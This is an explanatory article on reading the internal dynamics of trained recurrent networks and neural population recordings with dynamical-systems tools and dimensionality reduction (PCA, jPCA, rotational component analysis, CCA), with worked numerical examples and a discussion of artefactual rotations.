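# Reading the internal dynamics of trained recurrent networks and agents with dimensionality reduction

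## Hidden states as moving points

A recurrent neural network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only memory of what came before. Engineers use these networks to process sequences and control machines. Neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks and compare their activity with recordings from brains. In both cases an optimisation procedure sets the connection weights, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the trained network does its task.

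One way to read a recurrent network's internal dynamics is to use the mathematics of dynamical systems, the study of how things change under a fixed rule. Researchers treat the hidden state as a point, follow its movement, and look for places where it rests, circles or gets pulled in. Because the point moves in hundreds of dimensions, they usually project its path onto two or three first. The most common method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. Much of this approach developed through work on recordings of real neurons, where Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) named it "computation through neural population dynamics" in their paper *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*.

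### From update rule to trajectory

Every recurrent network has an update rule of the form

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

where h(t) is the hidden state at step t, x(t) is the input and F is the function that training has shaped. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define a state as the set of variables that, together with the present input, determines what happens next without any need for the past history. A feedforward network, which maps each input straight to an output, has no such state. Simple recurrent networks have one, and so do their gated relatives, the LSTM and the GRU, in which extra learned terms control how much of the old state survives each step.

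Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, used a network of 100 units in which F is the rule h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + m y(t+1)). The matrix W holds the connections among the units, the vector m holds the input weights, y is a single input number, and tanh squashes each unit's value into the range from −1 to 1. The state space of this network has 100 axes, one per unit. A run of 50 steps gives 50 points in that space, which form a trajectory when joined in order. Running the network on another version of the task, called a condition, gives another trajectory under the same F.

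Because F is the same function at every step, two runs that reach exactly the same hidden state and then receive the same inputs must stay together from then on. Trajectories often cross in a two-dimensional projection, but the hidden states at a crossing are usually far apart along a direction the projection has dropped.

Two or three dimensions may sometimes be enough because training can give W a very simple structure. Ger and Barak observed that W in their trained network was often close to "rank one". A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector p and a row vector qᵀ, so W h equals p multiplied by the single number qᵀh for any h. If one also drops the tanh, each new hidden state is a multiple of p plus a multiple of m, so the 100-dimensional point stays in the plane spanned by p and m. W may not have such a simple structure in networks trained on harder tasks.

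### Where trajectories settle

In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2021) define an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. This definition applies only to a system that runs by itself, so the input below is constant or absent except for brief pulses.

The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point, a state that F leaves unchanged and that nearby states move toward. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) uses the "flip-flop" task as its introductory example. In this task, the output must match the sign of the most recent input pulse. Two stable fixed points are enough to store this bit, one for plus and one for minus. Between them is a saddle, an unstable fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. A large enough pulse pushes the state past the saddle,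 and the state then settles at the other stable point. After a smaller pulse, it returns to where it started. In networks trained to hold three bits, the eight stable points typically sit at the corners of a cube, with unstable points along its edges.

An attractor's basin is the region of states that flow to it. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental test for basins by Wills and colleagues, using rats that had learned a square and a circular enclosure. In four of six animals, the "place cells" of the hippocampus, which fire at particular locations, had distinct patterns for the two shapes. When those rats explored octagonal enclosures intermediate between the square and the circle, the firing switched abruptly from one pattern to the other instead of blending them, as expected if each pattern had its own basin. Leutgeb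 and colleagues found more graded transitions in a similar experiment, so the abrupt switch does not occur under every such procedure.

A line attractor is a continuous line of resting states. The network's state returns to the line when pushed off it but stays put when moved along it, so the network can keep a running total by shifting its state a little with each new piece of evidence. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports such a line in networks trained to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A ring attractor is a line attractor whose ends meet, which suits a variable such as heading, where 359 degrees is next to 0. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes a bump of activity among the fruit fly's "compass" neurons that follows the fly's turns and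 persists when it stops.

A limit cycle is an isolated closed trajectory and, as used here, one that nearby trajectories approach. A gait is a natural example because the same sequence of muscle commands has to recur with every stride and resume after a stumble. The state's position along the loop, called its phase, indicates which part of the stride comes next. Limit cycles and ring attractors are easy to confuse in a projection because the plotted states can form the same circle in both. The state keeps moving around a limit cycle but can rest at any point on a ring attractor, so telling them apart requires the order of the points in time.

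In a chaotic system, almost identical starting states end up far apart even though the update rule contains no randomness. A tiny separation d grows on average like d·exp(λt), where the rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is negative, the states converge instead. A network with chaotic dynamics can still perform a task correctly. Versteeg and colleagues include a network that compares two cues presented one after the other and reports whether they match. When the input is weak, nearby trajectories diverge as they would in a chaotic system, but the output is still correct in the response period.

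The weights influence which of these a network has. According to Khona and Fiete, in simple rate models, symmetric connections (unit A affects unit B exactly as B affects A) allow only fixed points, while large networks with strong asymmetric connections generically produce limit cycles or chaos.

### Eigenvalues as growth and rotation

Researchers use linear maps to describe how fast a state approaches an attractor and whether it spirals on the way. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (Shenoy and Kao, 2021) presents the linear system x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) as the simplest model of population dynamics, where x is the state and u is the input. With no input, each step multiplies the state by the matrix A.

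Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, multiplying by the matrix only rescales the state, and the scale factor is the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves the component along its eigenvector at every step, 2 doubles it, and 1 preserves it. Some matrices also have pairs of complex eigenvalues, written r(cos θ ± i sin θ). Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the state rotates by the angle θ and grows or decays by a factor of r at every step.

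Take r = 0.95 and θ = 20 degrees. In suitable coordinates the matrix is 0.95 times a rotation by 20 degrees:

A = [0.893, −0.325; 0.325, 0.893]

A state that starts at (1, 0) moves in one step to (0.893, 0.325), which is 0.95 from the origin. After 9 steps it has turned 180 degrees and is at about (−0.63, 0). After 18 steps of 20 degrees each, it has completed a loop, and its distance from the origin is 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.40. After a second loop, the distance is about 0.16. With r = 1.05 instead, one loop would multiply the distance by about 2.4.

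When r is exactly 1, the state circles forever at its starting radius. This is not a limit cycle, because every circle has a slightly larger one next to it and nothing pulls the state from one to the other. A linear system cannot have a limit cycle, so a good linear fit with strong rotation is not evidence of one.

The line attractor needs an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and smaller ones in every other direction. If the eigenvalue along the line is 0.99 instead, the running total decays to 37% of its value in 100 steps. Khona and Fiete describe a similar need for precision in circuits of linear neurons, where feedback must cancel decay exactly. Researchers therefore look for slow points, which are states that F barely changes, as well as exact fixed points.

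Trained networks are nonlinear, but they behave almost linearly close to a fixed point h*, which has to be found by numerical search. A small displacement d from h* becomes roughly J d one step later, where J is the Jacobian at h*, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. If every eigenvalue of J has magnitude below 1, the fixed point is stable; if some exceed 1 and others do not, it is a saddle. However, eigenvalues describe long-run behavior. When the eigenvectors are far from perpendicular, a displacement can grow substantially before it decays, even if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1.

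Neuroscience papers often use continuous time instead, with dx/dt = M x. An eigenvalue a + ib of M then gives growth at rate a and rotation at rate b, so the boundary between decay and growth is at a = 0 rather than at eigenvalues of size 1.

### Why single units are hard to read

Instead of using this geometry, one could plot each unit's activity against time. Physiologists did the equivalent for decades, recording neurons one at a time and drawing tuning curves, which relate a cell's firing rate to a stimulus or a movement. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) still count tuning curves among the most direct descriptions of many sensory systems. Tuning curves work less well in higher brain areas because neurons there have mixed selectivity, meaning that their firing depends on nonlinear combinations of task variables. What a neuron encodes can also change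 within a single trial.

Churchland and Cunningham, in *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches*, report that neurons in monkey motor cortex typically responded most strongly for different reaches at different moments of a trial. In each trial, the monkey saw a target, waited for a go cue and then reached. On the traditional view, a neuron prefers some direction while the animal prepares and shows the same preference more strongly during the movement. The recorded neurons rarely behaved this way.

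Rotation offers a simple way to get such behaviour. Suppose the population state rotates in a plane, starting from a different point for each reach. A neuron that reflects one axis of the plane then has a response roughly like r cos(θt + φ), where the starting point sets r and φ. If two reaches differ in φ, the neuron responds more strongly to one reach at some times and to the other at other times, so it has no stable preference even though the population follows one rule. Churchland and Cunningham found that two such oscillations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle across 27 kinds of reach with a correlation of 0.98, when only phase and amplitude varied between reaches. Random mixtures of those patterns also resembled the recorded neurons, even though they had not been fitted to them. These results make the rotational account plausible but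 do not establish that the cortex works that way. The same group looked for the rotation in the recordings using jPCA, which fits a purely rotational linear system.

Memory gives a second reason to look at populations. Barak and colleagues compared population states across the delay in a task where monkeys remembered the frequency of a vibration. According to Bayones and colleagues, information about the frequency persisted even though the state that carried it kept changing. A researcher who followed only one cell could easily have concluded that the memory was lost.

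Technology also encouraged the study of populations, since electrodes can now sample hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019) describes a trend towards treating populations as the essential unit of computation. Bayones and colleagues regard single neurons and populations as complementary levels of analysis, which seems the safer position for artificial networks too. In a purely linear network, one can replace every hidden state h by Qh, for any invertible matrix Q, and adjust the weights to match. The outputs stay exactly the same while the activity of individual units can look quite different, so single units have no privileged meaning. A function like tanh acts on each unit separately and removes most of that freedom, so single units in real networks may still be worth studying.

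### Fixed inputs and closed loops

If the experimenter holds the input constant for a stretch, F becomes a rule that depends only on the hidden state and has its own fixed points. Changing the input replaces these fixed points with a different set. Versteeg and colleagues show this in a network that has to remember an angle and later report it. During the delay, the network stores the angle as a position on a ring of fixed points. When the response phase begins, the ring rotates into directions of state space that affect the output.

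An agent's actions change the inputs it receives next, so the agent and its environment form a closed loop. The rule governing this loop acts on the joint state of environment and network. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines attractors for the pair (s, h) of environment state and hidden state. In this setup, the joint state also jumps when an episode ends, because the environment resets while the hidden state carries over.

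Ger and Barak's task shows how much the loop can matter. Their network observes the position of a mass and applies a force to bring it to rest at a target. Early in training, the recurrent weights are negligible, and the network pushes back in proportion to position. Position and velocity then evolve under the matrix [1, 1; σ, 1], which has eigenvalues 1 ± √σ. Here σ is the overlap between the input and output weights. If σ = −0.04, the force is −0.04 times the position, and the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, with magnitude 1.02 and an angle of about 11 degrees. The mass oscillates with a period of about 32 steps, and each oscillation is nearly twice as wide as the last. The hidden state is driven by position, so it oscillates too.

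Neither the mass nor the network oscillates on its own. Without a force the mass drifts at constant speed, and with a constant input the network's state stays still. An analyst who saw only the hidden state might think the network contains an oscillator, when the oscillation arises only from the loop connecting the network and the mass. Versteeg and colleagues describe a similar problem in a network that controls a simulated arm with six muscles. After a bump to the hand, the network's activity traces a regular rotation, and they regard separating the network's own dynamics from those of the coupled arm as the main challenge of that dataset.

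Any picture of this kind therefore raises two questions: what it reveals about how a trained system computes, and where trained systems differ from biological circuits. The first is much easier to answer for artificial networks, because a researcher can read every weight, restart the network from any state and hold its input constant. With brain recordings, researchers have to infer the dynamics by fitting a model, and Versteeg and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce recorded activity almost perfectly and still get them wrong. On the second question, Shenoy and Kao describe a "realism gap". Recurrent networks usually model firing rates rather than spikes, and they use fixed weights, while synapses change from moment to moment. Some have no anatomical constraints on which units connect, so their trajectories could match those of a brain area with quite different wiring.

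## How PCA, jPCA and newer methods find structure

Projecting a hidden state onto a plane requires choosing two directions in state space. In a network of 100 units, each direction is a list of 100 weights, and the coordinate along it is the weighted sum of the units' activity. The same activity can look like a tangle in one plane and a circle in another, depending on which directions the method chooses.

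### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions along which the network's activity varies most. It subtracts each unit's mean activity, then computes the covariance matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the mean-subtracted activities of units i and j. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, and the eigenvalue of each one is the variance of the data along it.

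Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so their covariance matrix is C = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]. The eigenvalues are 1.8, for the direction in which both units rise and fall together, and 0.2, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The first component holds 1.8/2 = 90% of the variance, so it can describe each state fairly well with one number instead of two. Whether the other 10% matters depends on how the network uses it. If the network's output is the difference between the two units, it depends entirely on the second component.

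PCA also doesn't use the order of time points. Shuffling them leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so the components stay the same. A rotation is easy to see in a PCA plot only if its plane lines up with two of the leading components.

### The steps of jPCA

*Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) introduced jPCA to find such planes. The paper has about 1,500 citations, according to The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper*. One of its data sets, with 55 neurons from a monkey making 27 kinds of reach, can illustrate the steps.

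They first averaged each neuron's firing rate over repeated trials of the same condition, aligned to the start of the movement. The data sets had an average of 810 trials per neuron, so averaging removed most of the noise. It also removed real differences between trials, so the averaged trajectory may not match any single trial. A trained network without internal noise gives the same trajectory every time it runs on the same input, so it needs no averaging.

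They then normalised the rates so that a few very active neurons would not dominate. "Soft" normalisation divides each neuron's rate by its range plus a constant. With a constant of 5 spikes per second, a neuron whose rate spans 95 spikes per second ends up with a range of 0.95, and one that spans 5 ends up with 0.5. Weak neurons therefore still contribute, but less than strong ones.

Next, at every time point, they subtracted each neuron's average across conditions, leaving only how each kind of reach differs from the average reach. Churchland and colleagues found that without this step the projections often show much the same rotation for every condition, so 27 conditions provide little more information than one. Trajectories that start in different places give a better test of whether they all follow the same rule.

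The subtraction discards activity that the conditions have in common, so a jPCA plot leaves it out. Stavisky, Willett and colleagues measured this shared activity in two people with paralysis who could still speak (*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, 2019). They used demixed PCA (dPCA), which separates activity that depends on the condition from activity that does not. Around the go cue, the largest component was 98.7% the same across words in one participant and 87.3% in the other.

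The fourth step is ordinary PCA, and Churchland and colleagues kept six components. They used 200 milliseconds of activity sampled every 10 milliseconds, so in the example a matrix with 55 rows and about 540 columns shrinks to one with six rows. Keeping only six components guards against finding a rotation by searching a very large space, because any pattern that jPCA displays must already be prominent in the population.

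The fifth step fits the dynamics. The derivative of the state, ẋ, is approximated by the difference between neighbouring time points, and a regression finds the matrix K that best satisfies

ẋ ≈ K x, with Kᵀ = −K

The condition on K makes it skew-symmetric, meaning each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, so the diagonal is zero. In six dimensions this leaves 15 free numbers instead of 36. As *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* points out, a skew-symmetric matrix always makes the derivative perpendicular to the state. The fitted state can therefore move around the origin but never toward or away from it.

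The eigenvalues of K come in imaginary pairs ±iω, each with its own plane and rotation rate ω. Six dimensions contain three such planes, which are mutually perpendicular. jPCA plots the plane with the largest ω, where the fitted rotation is fastest. This plane does not necessarily capture the most variance. Churchland and colleagues oriented the axes by convention so that the net rotation ran anticlockwise, but that choice does not force all the conditions to rotate the same way.

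One could instead fit an unconstrained matrix M and use its eigenvectors. Churchland and Cunningham prefer K for three practical reasons. K lets them test for rotation in some dimensions when other dimensions contain different patterns, its planes are perpendicular, and K and M were typically very similar in their recordings anyway.

### Rotations in monkey motor cortex

Churchland and colleagues applied this procedure to nine data sets from four monkeys. Seven were recorded with single electrodes and contained 469 neurons in total. The other two were recorded with implanted arrays and contained 364 signals from single neurons or small groups. Each data set covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach. Two of the monkeys made only straight reaches. The other two also reached around barriers, curving clockwise or anticlockwise.

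Within each data set, the population state rotated in the same direction for all kinds of reach, even when the hand moved in opposite directions or curved in opposite ways, so the rotation did not simply copy the path of the hand. Its phase followed from the state at the end of preparation. The rotation lasted only 1 to 1.5 cycles, at up to about 2.5 cycles per second.

The jPCA plane captured 28% of the variance on average, nearly as much as the second and third principal components together (29%), so the rotation was a large part of the activity. Most data sets had two or three perpendicular planes with rotations at different frequencies, which together captured 50–70% of the variance.

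Comparing fast and slow reaches helped test whether the rotation reflected hand velocity. If neurons encode the velocity of the hand, their activity should unfold faster during faster reaches. In the two monkeys instructed to reach quickly or slowly, the rotation was slightly slower for fast reaches (8.8 versus 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 versus 13.5 in the other), but the loop was larger. This fits the oscillation model of muscle commands described earlier, in which the frequencies stay the same for every reach.

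Churchland and colleagues also ran jPCA on simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, simulated neurons tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, and recordings from the monkeys' muscles. None of these datasets showed consistent rotations. The muscle recordings are an especially good comparison because muscle activity, like neural activity, rises and falls several times during a reach. A rotation requires two such patterns that stay about a quarter of a cycle apart in every condition, and the muscle recordings did not contain them.

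The source of the rotation is less clear. The hand does not move for roughly the first 150 milliseconds, so feedback from the moving arm cannot explain the start of the rotation. Feedback might contribute after that, as in the closed loops described earlier. Churchland and colleagues leave open whether the circuit lies within motor cortex or includes loops through the spinal cord and deeper brain structures.

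Researchers have since used jPCA to study tasks other than reaching. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* lists applications in monkeys, humans, mice and rats, with tasks that include grasping, estimating time intervals and making perceptual decisions.

### Scoring the rotation

A plot can look convincing for many reasons, so Churchland and colleagues also measured how well rotation described the data. They fitted the derivative with the skew-symmetric K and again with an unconstrained M, then divided the first R² (the share of the derivative's variation that a fit explains) by the second. M can describe growth, decay and shear as well as rotation, so it always fits at least as well as K, and the ratio cannot exceed 1. In their recordings, K fitted nearly as well as M.

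In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) obtained a ratio of 0.77 over all six dimensions, using recordings from one of the same monkeys. They also trained a recurrent network of 200 units to produce the hand velocities for reaches in 13 directions, and its ratio was 0.74.

The right baseline for such values is well above zero. Any matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part. If the states have equal variance in every direction, the ratio is the skew-symmetric part's share of the sum of M's squared entries. For a 6 × 6 matrix of independent random numbers, this share averages 15/36, or about 0.42.

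The ratio can also be high when both matrices fit the data poorly. If K explained 15% of the variation in the derivative and M explained 18%, the ratio would be 0.83. It is therefore better to report R² for K as well, as Stavisky and colleagues did. Their results also show how much R² can depend on which dimensions it covers. In their first participant, K explained 81% of the variation within the jPCA plane and 61% across all six components. In the second, whose recordings were weaker, the figures were 32% and 15%.

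Two small examples show what the fit gets wrong even without noise. In two dimensions, K has the form [0, −ω; ω, 0], and least squares gives

ω = Σ(x₁ẋ₂ − x₂ẋ₁) / Σ(x₁² + x₂²)

where the sums run over all the sampled states. Assume that x₁ and x₂ have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Then ω reduces to half the difference between the lower-left and upper-right entries of M.

Start with a spiral that decays slowly:

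M = [−0.1, −2; 1, −0.1]

The fit gives ω = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, so K = [0, −1.5; 1.5, 0], with eigenvalues ±1.5i. The squared entries of M add up to 5.02 and those of K to 4.5, so R² is 4.5/5.02, or about 0.90. The true eigenvalues are −0.1 ± 1.41i, so the true rotation is a little slower than the fitted one, and the state loses about 36% of its distance from the origin with every loop. It also follows an ellipse rather than a circle. The fitted model leaves out the decay, which matters most for judging whether a network's dynamics are stable, and the R² of 0.90 doesn't reveal the omission.

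Now take a pure shear:

M = [0, −2; 0, 0]

Here x₂ never changes, and x₁ moves at a constant velocity of −2x₂. Every state travels in a straight line, left if it is above the horizontal axis and right if it is below, and both eigenvalues of M are zero. The fit still gives a rotation, with ω = (0 + 2)/2 = 1, or a full loop every 6.3 units of time. The squared entries of K add up to 2 and those of M to 4, so R² is 0.5.

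The false rotation arises because a point that passes the origin in a straight line still changes its angle as seen from the origin. The score is fairly low here because x₁ and x₂ have equal variance. If x₂ had four times the variance of x₁, the same shear would give ω = 1.6 and an R² of 0.8, which is higher than the ratio for the monkey recordings.

In both examples M fits perfectly, so the ratio equals the R² of K and provides no additional check. The eigenvalues of M do reveal the decay in the spiral and the lack of rotation in the shear. Reporting them takes little extra work, because the ratio already requires fitting M. Plotting the trajectories over a longer time also helps, because a shear never closes a loop.

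A high score does not require real dynamics. Michaels and colleagues simulated neurons that were tuned to hand velocity and responded with different delays. The ratio for these simulated neurons was 0.79, slightly above that of the recordings. Researchers therefore compare the score with scores from surrogate data rather than relying on its size alone.

An unconstrained linear model is also more useful for prediction. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* (Kao, Ryu and Shenoy, 2017) tested such a model with two monkeys that moved a cursor through implanted electrodes. The researchers fitted a linear dynamical system to recordings at least two years old, then switched off more than half the electrodes and used the old dynamics to help interpret the remaining signals. One monkey hit 19.4 targets per minute this way, compared with 6.0 when the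 dynamics came from the remaining electrodes alone. The other hit 13.9, compared with 8.0. These results do not depend on whether the dynamics look rotational, and they suggest that a fitted linear rule can capture something lasting about a neural population.

### Rotational component analysis

jPCA can find a rotation only within the leading principal components, and it was designed for averaged trials. Some researchers have adapted it. *Methylphenidate modulates motor cortical dynamics and behavior*, for instance, describes a version for single trials that replaces the mean subtraction and PCA with a projection onto condition-dependent dimensions. Rotational component analysis (RCA), which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, introduced, makes a larger change by searching the whole state space for rotation directly.

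RCA starts from the angular current. For a state with coordinates x₁ and x₂ in some plane, and with c₁ and c₂ as the centre of the data, it is

j = (x₁ − c₁)ẋ₂ − (x₂ − c₂)ẋ₁

This is the angular momentum of a moving point per unit mass. It is positive for anticlockwise motion, negative for clockwise motion and zero for motion straight toward or away from the centre. When the centre is at the origin, jPCA sums this quantity in the numerator of ω.

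The accumulated current J between two neighbouring samples is the first starting coordinate times the change in the second, minus the second starting coordinate times the change in the first. The decaying rotation from the first section took the state from (1, 0) to (0.893, 0.325) in one step, so J is 1 × 0.325 − 0 × (−0.107) = 0.325. On the next step J falls to 0.293 because the state is closer to the centre.

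Chen and colleagues collect J over all such steps in the data and compute the score

σ = 2 (mean of J)² / (τ × variance of J)

where τ is the time between samples. Steady turning in one direction raises the mean. Noise and motion that turns back and forth raise the variance. RCA then adjusts the two directions that define the plane by gradient descent, keeping them perpendicular, until σ is as large as possible. It uses no information about the task or the behaviour.

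Doubling both coordinates multiplies J by four and both its squared mean and its variance by 16, so σ stays the same. A small rotation can therefore rank above a large one if it is more consistent. PCA instead favors high-variance directions, and so does jPCA, because it starts from the leading principal components.

RCA does not solve the shear problem, however. With the centre at the origin, the shear's angular current is 2x₂², which is never negative, so a short stretch of shearing motion gets a positive score. A steady current is better evidence of rotation in a long recording whose statistics do not drift, because the state has to come back from wherever it goes.

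Chen and colleagues compared RCA with jPCA on reaching data from one of the 2012 monkeys and from a man with a spinal cord injury. The monkey data had 137 units and 2,295 trials, and the human data had 880 reaches to eight targets. When they first averaged the trials by condition, both methods found rotations in both data sets. They then fitted both methods to the individual trials. For each trial in one chosen condition, they summed the angular current and divided the sum by the mean squared radius, which for a perfect circle gives the angle turned. The signal-to-noise ratio is the absolute mean of this quantity across trials divided by its standard deviation.

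| Data | RCA | jPCA |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque, one reach condition | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Human, one target | 1.90 | 0.98 |

If the values follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 0.89 means that about 81% of trials turn the same way overall, and 0.05 means about 52%, close to chance. The human ratios correspond to about 97% and 84%. RCA was therefore far better in the monkey data and moderately better in the human data.

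The comparison favours RCA in some respects. The signal-to-noise ratio measures consistent angular current, which is close to what RCA maximises, and it was calculated from trials that were also used for fitting. It also covers only one condition per data set. RCA scored highest on σ in all six data sets where Chen and colleagues looked for a single rotation, but they acknowledge that this is not an independent test, because RCA optimises σ. The strongest test is whether the plane predicts something that was not used to choose it.

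### A small share of the variance

Chen and colleagues ran such a test on recordings of 44 cortical regions in 25 mice, taken while the mice rested and while they learned to pull a lever after a tone. At rest, the first two principal components held 87% of the variance, but activity in their plane barely circulated. Activity in the RCA plane rotated strongly, though that plane held only 0.6% of the variance.

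The tone came after a random delay, so it sounded at different phases of the rotation. Chen and colleagues scaled each plane's coordinates to equal variance and measured how steeply the probability of a lever pull changed across the plane. In the RCA plane, it rose by about 15 percentage points per standard deviation in the steepest direction, compared with 8 in the jPCA plane and 5 in the PCA plane. The RCA plane's slope was also near the top of the range for 2,000 randomly chosen planes. They had found the RCA plane from resting activity alone, so it could not have been fitted to the behaviour.

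The prediction was still modest. In held-out sessions, position in the RCA plane separated trials with and without a pull with an AUC of 0.638. A random trial with a pull therefore scored higher than a random trial without one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues report no AUC for the PCA plane, so the claim that RCA predicts better rests on the steepness of the change.

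They also built a variant to find activity that circles two neighbouring centres in opposite directions. In the mice, activity circled one centre before the tone and the other afterwards. The position in this plane 2.7 seconds before the tone predicted the pull with an AUC of 0.612, and combining both planes raised the AUC to 0.677.

These results are evidence against keeping only the top few components and treating the rest as noise. A direction's share of the variance measures how much the activity moves along it, but the network may respond weakly to large movements and strongly to small ones. The RCA plane's share was not unusually low. The 42 dimensions outside the first two components shared 13% of the variance, so two average ones would hold about 0.6%. Any of those 42 dimensions could matter to behaviour, and a plot of the first two components shows none of them.

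The problem may often be smaller for trained networks. Chen and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 64 units to respond to a randomly timed cue, and it developed a rotation although the training did not require one. The RCA, jPCA and PCA planes were almost equally good at predicting the strength of the response, with gradients of 0.268, 0.255 and 0.254. They suggest that the task was so simple that the network used only a few dimensions, so the planes could not differ much. The methods may agree less on larger networks and harder tasks. But researchers can at least check whether a trained network's output weights point along the directions that PCA discarded, which is impossible in most brain recordings.

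RCA also found rotations in the brain activity of people at rest. The planes held 0.2% of the variance in functional MRI from 590 adults and 2.6% in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, from 71. The estimated periods were 51 seconds for MRI and 4.4 seconds for MEG, but the stretches of data used in the fits lasted only 36 seconds and 2 seconds. No stretch could contain a complete loop, so the periods are extrapolated from the average turning between neighbouring samples. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the time points and searched again, they found only weak, disorganised currents, so the turning depends on the order of events. It is still unknown whether MRI and MEG detect the same process.

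In a separate data set, the rotation score was lower in 82 people with early psychosis than in 53 healthy controls (P = 5 × 10⁻⁷), while variability along the first principal component did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues chose the plane using the same controls they then scored, which could inflate the controls' scores. The difference remained when they chose the plane from 26 controls and tested it on the other 27 and the patients (P = 0.0003). It also remained when they chose the plane from half the patients, which would be expected to shrink the difference. The group difference is therefore better supported than the interpretation of the loops.

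### Aligning two sets of trajectories

PCA, jPCA and RCA each describe a single set of trajectories. Comparing two networks trained on the same task requires matching their state spaces, because unit 12 in one network has no counterpart in the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes trajectories from both networks at the same conditions and time points and finds one direction in each state space so that the two projected time courses correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. To compute these directions, one rescales each data set to have equal variance in all directions and takes the singular value decomposition of the covariance between the two sets. The singular values are the canonical correlations, which range from 0 to 1 for a perfect match.

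Any invertible linear change of coordinates in either network leaves CCA's correlations unchanged. This is useful when the same computation can appear in different coordinates, but it also hides real differences. If one network's state circles clockwise and the other's anticlockwise at the same rate, a mirror reflection turns one trajectory into the other, and both correlations are 1. CCA's rescaling can also match directions with almost no activity in either network. Researchers usually run PCA first to prevent this, which again risks discarding small components that matter. Reducing the dimensions is hard to avoid, though, because CCA finds correlations of 1 even in random data once there are as many dimensions as time points.

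## When simple signals look like rotation

A loop in a projection can lead to three different claims: that the activity traces loops, that it loops more than its simple statistics predict, and that recurrent connections generate the loops. Simulated data help separate these claims because we know how the data were generated. In several simulations, the population appears to rotate even though no unit affects any other.

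### One bump with many delays

Suppose every unit carries the same bump of activity z(t), and unit i carries it with a delay τᵢ. If the delays are much shorter than the bump, then

z(t − τᵢ) ≈ z(t) − τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. Measure the delays from their average, so that they sum to zero. The population state is then z(t) times a vector of ones, minus z′(t) times the vector of delays. These two vectors are perpendicular, so the state moves in a plane. Apart from a common scale factor, its coordinates are z and −s z′, where s is the standard deviation of the delays.

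For a Gaussian bump with a height of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 60 milliseconds, and with s equal to 20 milliseconds, the state starts near (0, 0). At 60 milliseconds before the peak it is at (0.61, −0.20), because the early units are ahead of the late ones. It reaches (1, 0) at the peak and (0.61, 0.20) 60 milliseconds later, then returns to where it started. PCA subtracts the average state, which lies inside this loop, so the trajectory makes a full turn around the centre of the plot even though each unit only rises and falls once.

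The loops also turn in the same direction across conditions. If the bump is higher in some conditions than in others, subtracting the average across conditions keeps the loop for the high bumps and reflects it through the origin for the low ones. This reflection flips the sign of both coordinates, which doesn't change the angular current, the quantity that RCA uses to measure turning. For a Gaussian bump this current is proportional to s z²/σ², which is never negative, so every condition turns the same way at every moment. Delays alone can therefore produce a shared direction of rotation, which was one of the most striking features of the monkey recordings.

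The rotation speed can match too. An unconstrained linear fit to the two coordinates over the whole bump has eigenvalues ±i/(σ√2), which do not depend on the spread of the delays. For σ = 60 milliseconds this gives 11.8 radians per second, within the range of the monkey recordings. But the formula also predicts faster rotation for shorter bumps, so rotation should speed up if fast reaches shorten the bumps. In the monkeys it slowed slightly for fast reaches, which the simplest delay account does not explain.

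### Phantom oscillations

With longer delays, the approximation breaks down and the activity spreads over more dimensions. PCA then tends to find waves. If the delays are evenly spread, the covariance between the activity at two times depends only on the gap between them. Call this covariance c and, to avoid edges, let time run in a circle. Summing over all times t′ gives

Σ c(t − t′) cos(ωt′) = ĉ(ω) cos(ωt)

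for every frequency ω that fits the circle, where ĉ(ω) is a number. Multiplying by the covariance matrix only rescales the wave, so the wave is one of the principal time courses. The sine of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. PCA therefore finds them as a pair, and plotting one against the other draws a circle.

This result is not specific to neurons. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the principal components of physical systems on a regular grid to the waves that fit the grid, and the components' eigenvalues to the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations.

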